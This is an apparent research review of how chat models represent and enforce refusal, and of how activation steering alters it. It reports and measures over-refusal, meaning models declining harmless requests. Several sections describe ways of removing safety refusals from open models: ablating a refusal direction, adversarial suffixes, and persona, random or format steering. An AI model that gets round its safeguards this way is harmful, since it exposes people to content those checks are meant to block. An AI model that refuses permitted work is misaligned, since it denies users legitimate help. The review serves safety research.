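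These findings don't show how much dangerous knowledge the models have. Many of the test requests call for persuasive writing, such as a defamatory article about an invented scandal or a blackmail message. A model that can write well in those genres can comply without any secret information. Other requests require technical facts that the model may never have learned. Removing refusal makes it try to answer but doesn't give it those facts.

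The scores don't measure accuracy either. Llama Guard 2 checks whether an answer contains unsafe content, not whether its instructions would work, so a confident but useless answer can count as unsafe. The altered models also did somewhat worse on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model avoids common falsehoods, so their answers may be less reliable. Even accurate answers might add little to what a person could find with a search engine. A refusal rate close to zero shows only that the model has mostly stopped refusing. To measure the danger, researchers would have to ask experts to check the answers, or test whether people with access to the altered model can do something harmful that they couldn't do otherwise.

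### Was any of this new to attackers?

By 2024, researchers already knew that fine-tuning an open model on harmful examples could cheaply undo its safety training. Suppressing refusal from inside the model does the same thing, so it is fair to ask what this second method adds and whether publishing it was wise.

Arditi and colleagues compared ablation with fine-tuning. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on 243 harmful requests with matching answers, which took about ten minutes on one data-center chip. This worked slightly better than ablation, with only 8% of answers rated safe (see the earlier table). But it required a set of harmful answers, and the researchers found that a good set took real effort to make. Another model wrote five answers to each request, and they kept an answer only if it neither refused nor was rated safe. Ablation needs no harmful answers, and altering a 70-billion-parameter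 model with it cost less than $5 in computing.

In a forum post, *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*, the researchers argue that their method creates no new risks because fine-tuning was already cheap and widely known. In the paper, they concede that the method "marginally lowers the bar" for jailbreaking open models, but maintain that it doesn't substantially change the risk of releasing them. This reasonably answers the charge that publication made open models much more dangerous. It doesn't show that open models are safe to release, since the existence of one cheap attack doesn't make another less harmful. The researchers considered the risk from 2024 models fairly low and expected it to grow as models improved.

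They also see scientific value in the result because ablation tests a specific explanation of how a model refuses. If refusal had depended on many unrelated mechanisms, removing one direction should have left most of it intact. Fine-tuning changes many weights at once, so its success is weak evidence about how refusal works.

Safety researchers have since used the method to look for rare failures. If a model gives a harmful answer once in a million attempts, testers could sample thousands of answers without seeing one, but a model with many users would produce them regularly. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) partly removes the refusal direction, so that harmful answers come up more often, and samples from the altered model. The standard correction for this kind of sampling is to weight each answer by how much less likely it is under the original model,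 so an answer that the change makes a thousand times more likely counts a thousandth as much. Testers can then estimate how often the original model would fail without having to sample a failure from it.

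## What the refusal direction represents and whether there is only one

Arditi and colleagues found their refusal direction by comparing harmful requests with harmless ones. Chat models usually refuse the harmful ones and answer the harmless ones, so the direction could represent harm, refusal or a mixture of both. They also concluded that a single direction controls refusal, but other researchers have since found many that do.

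### Recognizing harm and deciding to refuse

Models sometimes answer harmful requests or refuse harmless ones, so refusal doesn't always match harmfulness. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, collected both kinds of mistakes and examined the activations at the last token of the user's request and at the last token of the whole prompt, which includes formatting tokens after the request. When the team left out those formatting tokens, models refused harmful requests much less often, which suggested that refusal forms at those tokens.

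The model made two kinds of mistakes: it answered some harmful requests and refused some harmless ones. The researchers compared its activations on these mistakes with its activations on harmful requests it refused and harmless requests it answered. At the end of the request, the harmful requests it answered were closer to the refused harmful ones. At the end of the prompt, they were closer to the answered harmless ones. The harmless requests it refused showed the opposite pattern. Thus, at the end of the request, the activations mostly reflect whether the request is harmful, and at the end of the prompt, they mostly reflect whether the model will refuse.

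The team then computed a harmfulness direction from the first token. In Llama 2, its cosine similarity with the refusal direction was only about 0.1. Adding either direction made models refuse harmless requests, so researchers can't distinguish the two by refusal rates alone. Zhao and colleagues therefore designed a test in which a model should agree, rather than refuse, if it represents a request as harmful. For example, they asked the model whether a user who wants to make a cake could cause harm, and told it to answer "Certainly" or "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction usually left it at "No".

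The result for the refusal direction is harder to interpret, because "No" was already the correct answer. The direction may have had no effect on the model's judgment, or it may promote the word "No". An example from Zhao and colleagues supports the second explanation. When the user wanted to make a bomb, adding the refusal direction changed the model's answer from "Certainly" to "No". Pushing a model toward refusal is unlikely to make it consider a bomb harmless, so the direction probably promotes words that models use to refuse.

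A reader commenting on the forum post *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* objected that answering "No" isn't a refusal, since a model that refuses declines to answer the question. The researcher who replied agreed that "refusal direction" mainly describes what the vector does, and that the vector may work in a shallow way by bringing out refusal words. But it can't be the only source of those words, because a model without its refusal direction could still repeat a refusal sentence when asked to, as the previous section described.

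With some jailbreak prompts, the refusal signal fell while the harmfulness signal stayed strong. Fine-tuning a model to accept harmful requests also had little effect on its harmfulness signal. A model can therefore answer a request that it still represents internally as harmful. *HARC* (2026) describes a training method intended to prevent this by coupling the harmfulness and refusal directions.

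*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) tests whether refusal depends on harm in particular or on a broader sense of right and wrong. Most of the evidence comes from OLMo-3-7B, an open model. Reblitz-Richardson computed a few directions for general moral content, then took 42 pairs of matched requests and copied part of the activation from one request in each pair to the other. The copied part at first included only harm, then more of the moral content. Copying more moral content changed the model's moral judgments more, but changed its refusals little beyond the effect of copying harm alone. About three-quarters of what influenced refusal lay outside the moral directions.

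Removing the refusal direction reduced OLMo's refusals from 25% to zero and hardly affected its moral judgments, which supports the separation that Zhao and colleagues found. In Llama, however, refusal seemed to depend on moral content more broadly, and the sample for Qwen was too small to settle the question.

The study also complicates the idea that refusal training reuses a distinction from pretraining. Arditi and colleagues had found that harmful requests already align with the refusal direction in pretrained models. Reblitz-Richardson used the same kind of requests to compute a separate direction for the pretrained OLMo. The cosine similarity between this direction and the finished model's refusal direction was only 0.155, about twice what chance would plausibly produce, and it did not increase over the last stage of pretraining. At least in this model, pretraining apparently provides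 a weak precursor and later training creates most of the refusal direction.

### Cones of refusal directions

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, looked for refusal directions by starting with a random vector and training it to meet three goals. Removing the vector should make the model answer harmful requests and leave its answers to harmless ones unchanged, and adding it should make the model refuse harmless requests.

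The trained directions had fewer side effects than the difference-in-means directions. Removing the difference-in-means direction from Gemma 2 9B lowered its TruthfulQA score from 61.1 to 52.8, while removing a trained direction lowered it only to 56.7. Across seven models, the loss was about 40% smaller on average with trained directions. Some of the damage to truthfulness therefore seems to come from other things the difference-in-means vector contains, not from the loss of refusal.

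The researchers then trained several perpendicular directions at once and required every mixture of them to work too. With two such directions, b₁ and b₂, the mixtures are

r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂, where λ₁ and λ₂ are zero or positive

For example, 0.6b₁ + 0.8b₂ has to control refusal as well as b₁ and b₂ do. The coefficients can't be negative because −b₁ would push the model toward compliance. If b₁ and b₂ are drawn as arrows at right angles, these mixtures fill the quarter of the page between them. With more directions, the mixtures fill a region called a cone, which Wollschläger and colleagues call a concept cone because all its directions control the same concept.

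They found cones with up to five dimensions in every model they tested, from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. They checked each cone by sampling 256 random directions from it and removing each one separately. In cones with more dimensions, more of the sampled directions worked poorly. Larger Qwen models supported cones with more dimensions, possibly because their activation vectors are longer and have room for more distinct directions.

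A cone contains infinitely many directions, but they don't all correspond to separate mechanisms. Even perpendicular directions can depend on each other. Removing one doesn't immediately change an activation's component along the other, but later layers compute their output from the whole activation. When Wollschläger and colleagues removed one of two perpendicular refusal directions, the other became weaker in later layers.

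They therefore looked for directions that pass a stricter test, which they call representational independence. Two directions are independent in this sense if removing either one does not change how closely the activations align with the other in any layer. They found several directions that came close to meeting this test. Each new one tended to suppress refusal less well than the one before, though still much better than a random vector. In Gemma 2 2B, removing more of these directions at once suppressed refusal more effectively, and removing four or more worked better than removing the difference-in-means direction. Removing several difference-in-means directions from different layers did not produce a similar improvement. The independent directions therefore seem to affect at least partly different mechanisms.

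The team also optimized an adversarial suffix, text added to the end of a prompt, to suppress one of the independent directions. With the suffix, the model complied 36% of the time, about as often as when they removed that direction.

The cones clearly show that many vectors can switch refusal on and off, but they are weaker evidence that the model itself uses many separate mechanisms. The researchers trained every direction on the same example answers, which they had produced by steering with the difference-in-means direction, so they were searching for other ways to get the same effect. Cheng and colleagues also found that refusal vectors pointing in quite different directions acted through about 90% of the same connections.

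### Eleven kinds of refusal

Models also decline requests that aren't harmful. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed a separate difference-in-means direction for each of 11 categories of refusal. Six concern safety or content policy, such as hate speech and unqualified professional advice. The other five cover questions that lack necessary information, questions with no definite answer, requests for something the model can't do, requests that treat the model as a person, and over-refusal. The team studied three chat models with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

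In Gemma 2 9B, the directions for different categories typically had cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6 with each other, and some pairs were close to perpendicular. Noise from small samples doesn't alone explain these differences, because directions computed from different samples of the same category had similarities of about 0.95 or more. The directions for safety categories were generally more similar to each other than to the rest.

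Yet steering along any of the 11 directions had much the same effect on how often the model refused. The researchers used 100 prompts that a model should refuse and 100 that it should answer, chosen so that the unsteered model refused half of each group. At the strengths they report for Gemma, every direction raised refusals to at least 92% in both groups. Weaker steering showed the same trade-off between correct and mistaken refusals, although most non-safety directions took effect more gradually. One clear exception was the direction for incomplete questions in Qwen, which hardly changed the refusal rate.

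The directions differed more in the reasons the model gave. A language model classified refusals of 25 harmful requests for each direction. Gemma cited its own limitations in every refusal when steered with the direction for requests that treat the model as a person. It cited safety or ethics in every refusal with the direction for inappropriate topics, and called the request unclear in 76% of refusals with the direction for incomplete questions. When asked how to steal money from an old lady, one model steered with this last direction replied that it didn't understand. In Llama, safety remained the most common reason for nine of the 11 directions, so the strength of the effect on refusal style varies between models.

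Khindkar and Povarova (2026), in *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, tested style more directly with questions that Gemma 2 9B already declined, such as requests to reveal its system prompt. When they added a direction computed from harmful and harmless requests, the model still mostly refused, but its use of words such as "harmful" and "illegal" rose from 2.55 to 10.37 per 100 tokens. Random vectors of the same length gave at most 2.16. The test used only ten questions, but the change appeared in all of them. When they instead amplified sparse autoencoder (SAE) features linked to harmful requests, the model sometimes refused harmless questions in the same style, and it warned one user that learning Spanish was potentially dangerous.

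Removing the directions showed a difference between them that adding them had not. When Joad and colleagues removed the safety direction, refusals in most safety categories collapsed, but models still declined about 30–50% of requests in the non-safety categories. They also computed a direction from a mixture of all 11 categories. On a test set that combined different kinds of refusals, removing this mixed direction reversed 87% of refusals in Qwen, 70% in Llama and 81% in Gemma. Removing a single-category direction usually reversed far fewer, with results from 0% to 74%. The main safety direction reversed less than 15% in each model, which is hard to reconcile with the collapse in the safety categories unless the combined set consisted mostly of other refusals.

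A simplified example shows how adding and removing directions can give such different results. Suppose that activations have four entries and the directions for three kinds of refusal are:

safety: (1, 1, 0, 0)

missing information: (1, 0, 1, 0)

inability: (1, 0, 0, 1)

All three directions have the same first entry, which determines whether the model refuses, while the other entries determine the reason it gives. Any two of the directions have a cosine similarity of 0.5, which is in the range that Joad and colleagues found. Adding any of them raises the first entry, so all three cause refusal, but in different styles.

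Suppose a question lacks information and its activation is (1, 0, 1, 0). Removing the component along the safety direction leaves (0.5, −0.5, 1, 0). Half of the common part remains, so the model may still refuse. Averaging the three directions preserves the common part but shrinks each specific part to a third, giving (1, ⅓, ⅓, ⅓). Removing the component along this average instead makes the first entry exactly zero for all three kinds of refusal.

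Real activations are more complicated, but the SAE analysis by Joad and colleagues fits this picture. Some features were active in many kinds of refusal, while others were active in only one or a few and matched particular reasons or subjects. The researchers could do this analysis only for Gemma and Llama, and only at one token.

Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, found even more overlap when they kept the topic constant. They wrote 213 sets of four prompts. In one type of set, one prompt asks for the phone number of an invented person, which the model can't know, and another asks for the number of a real person, which it shouldn't share. The other two are similar questions that the model can answer. In six models, the directions for the two kinds of refusal had cosine similarities of 0.70 to 0.79 in the layer where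 they were most alike. Joad and colleagues' categories also differed in topic, which may partly explain their lower figures.

Probes trained on safety refusals also detected refusals due to missing knowledge 80–86% of the time, but probes trained on missing-knowledge refusals detected safety refusals only 58–63% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Son and colleagues propose that a model first computes whether to refuse, then computes the specific reason in later layers.

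A single direction may explain over-refusal (refusing harmless requests) less well than it explains refusal of harmful requests. In *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026), removing one direction cut refusals of harmful requests from 68% to 20%. But when the model wrongly refused a harmless request, its activations lay among those for ordinary requests of the same task, so correcting these mistakes may require a different change for each kind of task.

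### Refusing because of an instruction

A model can also refuse because someone told it to. For example, if an operator instructs it to decline every request, it will decline to explain the difference between nuclear fission and fusion. In *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026) compared this kind of refusal with safety refusal in Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.1-8B.

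The researchers wanted to know how many directions it takes to control each kind of behavior. They used three methods to find sets of one, two, three and five directions, then added or removed all the directions in a set together. A behavior's "steering dimensionality" is the number of directions beyond which performance stops improving. They also checked that the answers remained coherent, because a model that stops refusing but writes nonsense is not being controlled.

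One direction was enough for safety refusal. Removing it stopped the model from refusing harmful requests, even when the prompt also told it to decline them, and removing more directions had little further effect. Different methods found different directions that worked about equally well, which agrees with Wollschläger and colleagues. However, one of the three methods failed in Llama.

In Llama, removing even five directions for refusal on instruction did little to stop these refusals. In Qwen, it changed the refusals but also made many answers incoherent. Removing the directions for safety refusal suppressed refusals of harmful requests, but had little effect when the model had been told to refuse everything.

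The comparison is not quite fair, because Wang and colleagues computed the two sets of directions differently. For safety refusal, they used activations at the end of harmful and harmless requests, before the model had written anything. For refusal on instruction, they used activations at the end of complete answers, after the model had refused or helped. These later activations may contain more about the finished answer than about the decision to refuse. The result shows that five directions found this way were insufficient, but another method might need fewer.

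Refusal on instruction is plausibly harder to switch off because the instruction remains in the prompt, and attention can copy information from it at every step of the answer. To stop the refusal, steering may have to interfere with the model's general ability to follow instructions, which would also explain the incoherent answers from Qwen.

Findings of one refusal direction and findings of many are largely compatible if we separate control from representation, because several directions can each turn off refusal. Wang and colleagues measured how few directions are enough to control safety refusal, while Wollschläger and colleagues looked for how many different ones could do it. Joad and colleagues showed that different kinds of refusal share one part and also have parts of their own. A single vector can change the shared part without representing everything the model uses when it refuses.

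### A compliant persona

The experiments so far mostly changed refusal directly, but Zhong and Li (2026), in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, changed the persona. They computed a direction for a compliant character using contrasting instructions, much as for other persona vectors, and added it while Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B processed 313 harmful requests.

Steering reduced Llama's refusals from 97.4% to 1.6% of requests, but only 42% of its outputs counted as compliance. Another 56% were degenerate, meaning incoherent or otherwise broken. The 42% figure may overstate compliance, because a stricter judge that scores how harmful an answer is gave a success rate of only 7%. Steering reduced Qwen's refusals from 69% to 32%, and 38% of its steered outputs were degenerate.

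The cosine similarity between the compliant persona and the refusal direction was −0.18 in Llama and −0.28 in Qwen. An exact reversal would give −1, so the compliant persona is not simply the refusal direction reversed. The refusal direction was also nearly perpendicular to the assistant axis, so moving a model away from its usual assistant character isn't the same as suppressing refusal.

Zhong and Li then tried to bring refusal back in Llama:

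| Change to Llama-3.1-8B | Refusals |
|---|---|
| None | 97.4% |
| Compliant persona added | 1.6% |
| Persona, with the refusal direction added earlier in the model | 2.6% |
| Persona, with the refusal direction added later in the model | 42.8–65.5% |
| Persona added, then its component removed in the same layer | 96.8% |
| Persona added, then its component removed slightly later | 85.9% |
| Persona added, then a random component removed | 1.6% |

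They conclude that the model still computes a refusal signal, but that the persona prevents later layers from turning it into a refusal. This would explain why restoring the signal helps in later layers but not in early ones.

The 96.8% figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers added the persona vector and removed its component in the same layer, so the second step largely undid the first. The 85.9% figure is more informative because at least one layer had processed the change before they removed the component. It shows that refusal can recover even after the persona has started to affect the computation.

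The experiment also couldn't show that the persona acts early in the model, because the researchers added its vector at a later point, where it can't change what earlier layers computed for the same token. This late change was enough to block a refusal, but a persona created by a prompt or by training may act elsewhere. The results also show that a strong refusal signal early in the model doesn't guarantee a refusal.

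*Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) gives related evidence from a multilingual mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some parts of its network for each token. Adding the harmfulness direction early in the model made refusal words more likely, but the effect faded within about two layers and was gone by the output. The same direction did cause refusal when its influence continued while the model wrote its answer. Refusal in this model therefore develops over the course of the answer rather than following from a single computation at the end of the prompt.

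### Models that reason before they answer

Reasoning models write a chain of thought before their final answer. This text becomes part of the input for every later token, so it can influence refusal in a way that isn't possible in models that answer immediately. Yang, Meier and colleagues studied this in *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026), using an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama that DeepSeek had trained to reason.

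They used 100 harmful requests, all of which the model normally refused, and steered it away from refusal under different conditions:

| Steering | Written reasoning | Requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| None | Original | 0% |
| Away from refusal | Original, kept fixed | 39–43% |
| Away from refusal | None | 70% |
| Away from refusal | Written anew under steering | 94% |
| None | Copied from a steered run | 48% |

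With the original reasoning in place, steering worked only 39–43% of the time, depending on whether the refusal direction was computed at the end of the request or at the end of the reasoning. Steering worked much better without any reasoning, so the original reasoning must have helped maintain the refusal. It worked best when it could also change the reasoning.

In the last row, steering was off and the model received only the reasoning from an earlier steered run. It still answered 48% of the requests, so text alone can carry part of the effect of steering. But 48% is far below 94%, so the activations also contribute something that the text doesn't contain.

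Yang and colleagues looked at some of the reasoning and noticed that the original versions emphasized ethical objections, which the steered versions left out. They did not check this in every case or test whether deleting the objections would change the answer. The text may influence the model in other ways, such as through its length or tone.

The researchers also found that searching for refusal phrases, the usual method, worked badly for this model. In a sample of 50 hand-labeled answers, it recognized only 36% of the refusals, while a safety classifier recognized 84%, so they used a classifier for the main results. The table shows the best result across the layers they tried, and all the results come from one fairly small model.

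Written reasoning also affects refusal in gpt-oss-20b, another reasoning model. Reblitz-Richardson found that refusal in this model depends on harm, as in OLMo, but that the model's reasoning can still lead it to refuse or to comply.

### Which claims survive

The narrow version of the original claim has held up well. In many ordinary chat models, removing one well-chosen direction is enough to stop most safety refusals. The problems begin when researchers treat that direction as unique, as a measure of harm, or as an explanation of every refusal. The results bear on different claims about refusal:

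| Study | What it refutes | What it leaves standing |
|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | The refusal direction is simply the model's representation of harm | Changing it can make a model refuse or comply |
| Wollschläger and colleagues | Only one direction can control refusal | One direction may be enough |
| Joad and colleagues | The safety direction accounts for every kind of refusal | Different kinds of refusal have a common part |
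| Wang and colleagues | A direction that stops safety refusals will also stop refusals on instruction | Safety refusal needs only one direction in the two models tested |
| Zhong and Li | A refusal signal early in the model guarantees a refusal | The model may compute that signal even when it doesn't refuse |
| Yang and colleagues | Refusal in a reasoning model depends only on the activations that researchers steer | Steering can still work if it also changes the reasoning |
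| Reblitz-Richardson | Refusal always draws on a model's broader sense of right and wrong | Removing one direction can stop refusal, as it did in OLMo-3 |

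## How steering for one purpose changes other behaviour

When researchers removed the refusal direction from open models, the models also became somewhat less truthful. Such side effects are common in steering. *SteeringSafety* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "entanglement" for cases where a change meant for one behavior also changes others. A side effect can be harmless, such as a slightly different tone, but several teams have found that steering for ordinary purposes also makes models easier to misuse.

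### Why one push moves several features

Suppose that activations have only two entries, and that a model has these two directions:

formal tone: a = (1, 0)

refusal: b = (0.5, 0.866)

Suppose the directions for formality and refusal both have length one, and the angle between them is 60°. Their dot product is 0.5, the cosine of 60°, so each added unit of formality raises the component along the refusal direction by half a unit. Adding 4 units of formality raises it by 2. If the angle were 120°, the dot product would be −0.5, and the same addition would lower that component by 2.

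The operator could remove the overlap before steering. Subtracting 0.5 × b from a leaves (0.75, −0.433), which has no component along b and keeps three-quarters of the push toward formality. If the two directions were only 10° apart, removing the overlap would leave 3% of that push.

Directions in real models are usually close to perpendicular, but there are thousands of them, so a steering vector can overlap slightly with many. Difference-in-means vectors also pick up unrelated differences between the two sets of examples. Even perpendicular directions can affect each other in later layers.

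### Which behaviors change

Siu and colleagues steered three small open models, from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, to suppress refusal, reduce hallucination or reduce bias. They then tested each steered model on 18 datasets, most of which had nothing to do with the purpose of the steering. They measured entanglement as

entanglement = √(average of (score after steering − score before)²)

over the datasets outside the target. Squaring keeps gains and losses from canceling. If three scores change by 6, −6 and 0 points, the plain average is zero, but the entanglement is 4.9 points.

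Steering barely changed reasoning scores, with entanglement below 2 points in every case. The largest changes were in social behavior, such as flattering users or prolonging conversations, and in moral and political judgment. Suppressing refusal made models more sycophantic. It also made Llama much worse at judging simple moral dilemmas, but hardly affected Qwen's judgments. Steering against hallucination made Gemma agree more often with left-leaning statements and Llama with right-leaning ones. Across models, these political shifts ranged from 28 points left to 25 points right.

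A developer who checked only knowledge and reasoning after steering would therefore have missed most of the damage. The results are also hard to predict, because they depend on the combination of model, method and target. Siu and colleagues hypothesise that superposition is the cause, but their experiments don't test this.

### Random directions and harmless features

*The Rogue Scalpel* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether vectors unrelated to refusal can weaken it. The researchers added random vectors to the activations of Llama, Qwen and Falcon models with 3 to 70 billion parameters, then tested the models on JailbreakBench, a standard set of 100 harmful requests. The models answered none of the requests without steering, but 1–13% of their answers were harmful with random steering, depending on the model and the request.

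The judge was another open model, Qwen3-8B, which the researchers told to count incoherent or repetitive text as safe. They checked 100 answers it had labeled harmful and agreed on 94. False alarms therefore explain only a small part of the increase. They didn't check how many harmful answers the judge missed, so the true rates could be higher.

In the main test, the researchers tried 1,000 random steering directions on each request. On average, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers 4.6% of the time and Qwen2.5-7B 3.8%. The steering was strong, but Llama's accuracy on general knowledge questions fell by less than 1%.

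Features from a sparse autoencoder (SAE) did about as much damage. With 1,000 of them, Llama's average was again 4.6%, and in a narrower test with a single request, SAE features did 1–4 points worse than random directions. Some of the most damaging features represented harmless things, such as verbs that express possibility or lists of options. Steering with a feature for Portuguese made the model answer in Portuguese, as intended, but also comply with a request it had refused before.

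Korznikov and colleagues stress that 817 of the 1,000 features produced at least one harmful answer. This count adds little to the average success rate, although it sounds worse. If every feature had a 4.6% chance of producing a harmful answer to each of 100 requests, about 99% of the features would produce at least one. The more useful finding is that a feature's success on one category of request hardly predicted its success on another. Even the most damaging feature worked on only 35 of the 100 requests, so developers can't screen features with a handful of test prompts.

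Korznikov and colleagues think that the vectors disturb the computation from which refusal develops. Overlap with the refusal direction doesn't seem to explain these results, because the 30 most damaging features had an average cosine similarity of only 0.027 with it, which is close to chance. The unsteered models refused every request in the test, so any disturbance that changed a decision could only make the results worse. The test would not have detected steering that made a model refuse a harmless request.

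### Ordinary traits and output formats

Developers don't normally steer with random vectors, so *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (Li, Fastowski and colleagues, 2026) tested vectors for traits such as sycophancy, openness and self-awareness. The researchers used multiple-choice questions to compute these vectors for six open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. They then sent the steered models the JailbreakBench requests, either unchanged or with one of two simple jailbreaks.

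Li and colleagues found that steering raised the attack success rate by up to 57 percentage points or lowered it by up to 50, depending on the trait. The largest changes occurred with jailbreaks. Without one, steering typically changed the rate by less than 15 points, though there were exceptions. For example, steering a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model toward self-awareness raised its rate from 4% to 42%.

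A trait's meaning was a poor predictor of how steering toward it would affect safety. Steering toward sycophancy made models more compliant, as one might expect, but steering toward either coordination with other AIs or opposition to LGBTQ rights made them safer. Steering toward opposition to LGBTQ rights also made models refuse many more harmless requests, so at least part of the apparent safety came from refusing more requests in general.

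Li and colleagues attribute the pattern to the vectors' overlap with the refusal direction. Attack success rose with vectors that pointed partly against this direction and fell with vectors that pointed partly along it. Under one of the jailbreaks, cosine similarity with the refusal direction explained at least 85% of the variation in the vectors' effects in five of the six models, but only 2% in the smallest model.

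To test whether the overlap causes the effect, the researchers removed it from each vector, as in the example with formality. If overlap with this one direction were the whole cause, the change in attack success should have disappeared. In the five larger models, it shrank by only about 15–25% on average. In the 14-billion-parameter model, for instance, the average change under one jailbreak fell from 20.6 to 17.4 points. Overlap therefore predicts the damage well but directly accounts for only a small part of it. Li and colleagues suggest that the vectors also overlap with other refusal directions, or that later layers restore what the researchers removed.

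This account is compatible with the near-zero overlap in *The Rogue Scalpel* because the two teams used different kinds of vectors. Li and colleagues computed each trait vector by contrasting activations for the same multiple-choice questions paired with opposite answers, and that contrast may include some tendency to comply or refuse. *The Rogue Scalpel* used random vectors and SAE features, which don't come from such a contrast and so may act differently.

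A vector for an output format can weaken refusal. Xiong, He and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Externalities*, steered three open models to answer in JSON, a machine-readable format. In Llama 2 7B, steering raised the share of valid JSON from 61% to 74% on prompts that asked for it, but it also raised the share of harmful requests the model answered from 0% to 11.5%. The success rate of one jailbreak rose from 77% to 89%. In this test, the developer controlled the steering and the attacker could only write prompts.

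Xiong and colleagues also tested a compliance vector, which they had computed from harmless requests only. It raised the rate of harmful answers in Llama 3 8B from 2% to 38.5%. This is less surprising than the JSON result, because the compliance vector was a refusal vector with its sign reversed.

Their explanation uses the same arithmetic as the two-dimensional example. Suppose that a model refuses when an activation h has a high enough score w · h, where w is a direction for harmfulness. After steering with αv, the score is

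w · (h + αv) = w · h + α(w · v)

If w · v is negative, steering makes every request register as slightly less harmful in the later layers, and requests just above the threshold fall below it. The researchers also found that steering changed the model's predictions most in the first few words of an answer, where a model usually starts either to refuse or to help. For example, if the model has to start its answer with a JSON bracket, it can't open with an apology as it might when refusing.

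### Steering against over-refusal

A developer may want to change refusal itself, so that a model stops declining harmless questions that merely sound dangerous, such as how to make a prop knife for a play. At the University of Maryland, Goyal and Daumé, in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (2026), asked whether this also weakens proper refusal. They call the ability to change only the intended behavior specificity, and they test three kinds:

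- general specificity: the model keeps its fluency and its knowledge
- control specificity: it still refuses plainly harmful requests
- robust specificity: it still refuses them when a jailbreak is added

The researchers applied five steering methods to four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. They included refusals of harmful requests among the examples of desired behavior, so that the vectors would preserve proper refusal. These are the results for difference-in-means:

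| Model | Harmless requests answered | Safe on harmful requests | Safe on harmful requests with a jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 84% → 92% | 97% → 93% | 55% → 27% |
| Qwen 7B | 84% → 94% | 88% → 86% | 60% → 44% |
| Llama 3B | 68% → 100% | 95% → 87% | 92% → 77% |
| Gemma 2B | 63% → 81% | 92% → 96% | 60% → 44% |

Steering reduced over-refusal, and the models still refused most plain harmful requests. Their resistance to jailbreaks fell much more, by 5 to 30 points across all methods and models, and the drop was often largest for the methods that most reduced over-refusal. General ability mostly stayed the same. Testing only over-refusal and plain harmful requests would have made the steered models look safer than they were.

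To find out why, Goyal and Daumé plotted the models' activations. Harmful requests with a jailbreak lay much closer to harmless requests than harmful requests without one did. A vector that makes a model more willing to answer requests in that region will therefore also make it more willing to answer the jailbroken ones. The plot shows only the two main components of activations with thousands of entries, so it supports this explanation but doesn't prove it.

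One of the five methods removes the overlap between the over-refusal direction and the direction for proper refusal. It reduced jailbreak resistance by 9–12 points in the three smaller models, compared with 15–16 for difference-in-means. In the largest model, it reduced resistance by 25 points, only slightly better than the 28 for difference-in-means.

### Prompts on which steering fails or reverses

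Steering can also fail to produce the behaviour it is meant to produce. Even when the average effect is positive, the vector may do nothing or have the opposite effect on some prompts. For example, if steering raises a trait by 2 points on 70 prompts and lowers it by 2 points on 30, the average is still a gain of 0.8 points.

Tan, Chanin and Lynch (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, were among the first to study systematically how reliably steering vectors work. They found that success depended mostly on the behavior being steered and less on the model. For several concepts, a reasonable change to the prompt was enough to make a vector fail. Torop, Masoomi and Dy (2026) report in *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors* that in some of these experiments, steering moved between 3% and 50% of examples in the wrong direction.

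Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, looked for the cause of unreliable steering in the examples used to compute a vector. They found that steering worked better when the differences between paired activations pointed in similar directions. For example, if three pairs give the differences (3, 0), (−1, 3) and (−1, −3), their average is (0.33, 0). A vector computed this way represents none of the pairs well, and two of the three differences point partly against it.

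In a thesis on the same question, Braun (2026) examined 36 behaviors in Llama 2 7B and concluded that steering is unreliable when a single direction is too simple to represent the behavior. Poor agreement among the activation differences used to compute the direction is a warning sign that developers can measure before they steer.

Torop and colleagues found that some vectors reliably detect a concept but suppress it on most prompts when added to the model's activations. They found these inverted vectors in the outputs of single attention heads, in three models and for five concepts. An operator who steered with the vectors that best detect a concept would therefore be steering partly in the wrong direction.

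Adding inverted vectors made activations in later attention heads look as if the concept were absent. The researchers used this pattern to decide which vectors to reverse, without generating any text. Reversing them improved an established steering method in 27 of 30 experiments, by 0.9% to 138%.

### Better vectors

Researchers who favor steering can reply that many of these side effects come from carelessly built vectors. The best evidence for this is *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?* (Li and Kasneci, 2026), by two of the researchers behind the safety pitfalls study. They trained a direction to remove from each steering vector, instead of assuming that the known refusal direction was the right one. After the removal, the steered model had to refuse harmful requests at least as often as the original, still show the intended trait, and not refuse more harmless requests.

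They tested vectors for corrigibility (accepting correction), power-seeking and self-awareness under seven conditions, including three kinds of jailbreak that they hadn't used in training. The average attack success rates were:

| Model | No steering | Original vector | Refusal direction removed | Trained direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.5% | 35.0% | 33.6% | 15.7% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 9.0% | 26.8% | 18.8% | 7.5% |
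| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.5% | 12.5% | 10.8% | 2.3% |

The corrected vectors kept 88–113% of the original steering effect, depending on the model. They raised refusals of borderline harmless requests by at most about 4 points compared with the original vectors. In one Llama test, removing the limits on over-refusal and on changes to the trait raised refusals of harmless requests by 50 points.

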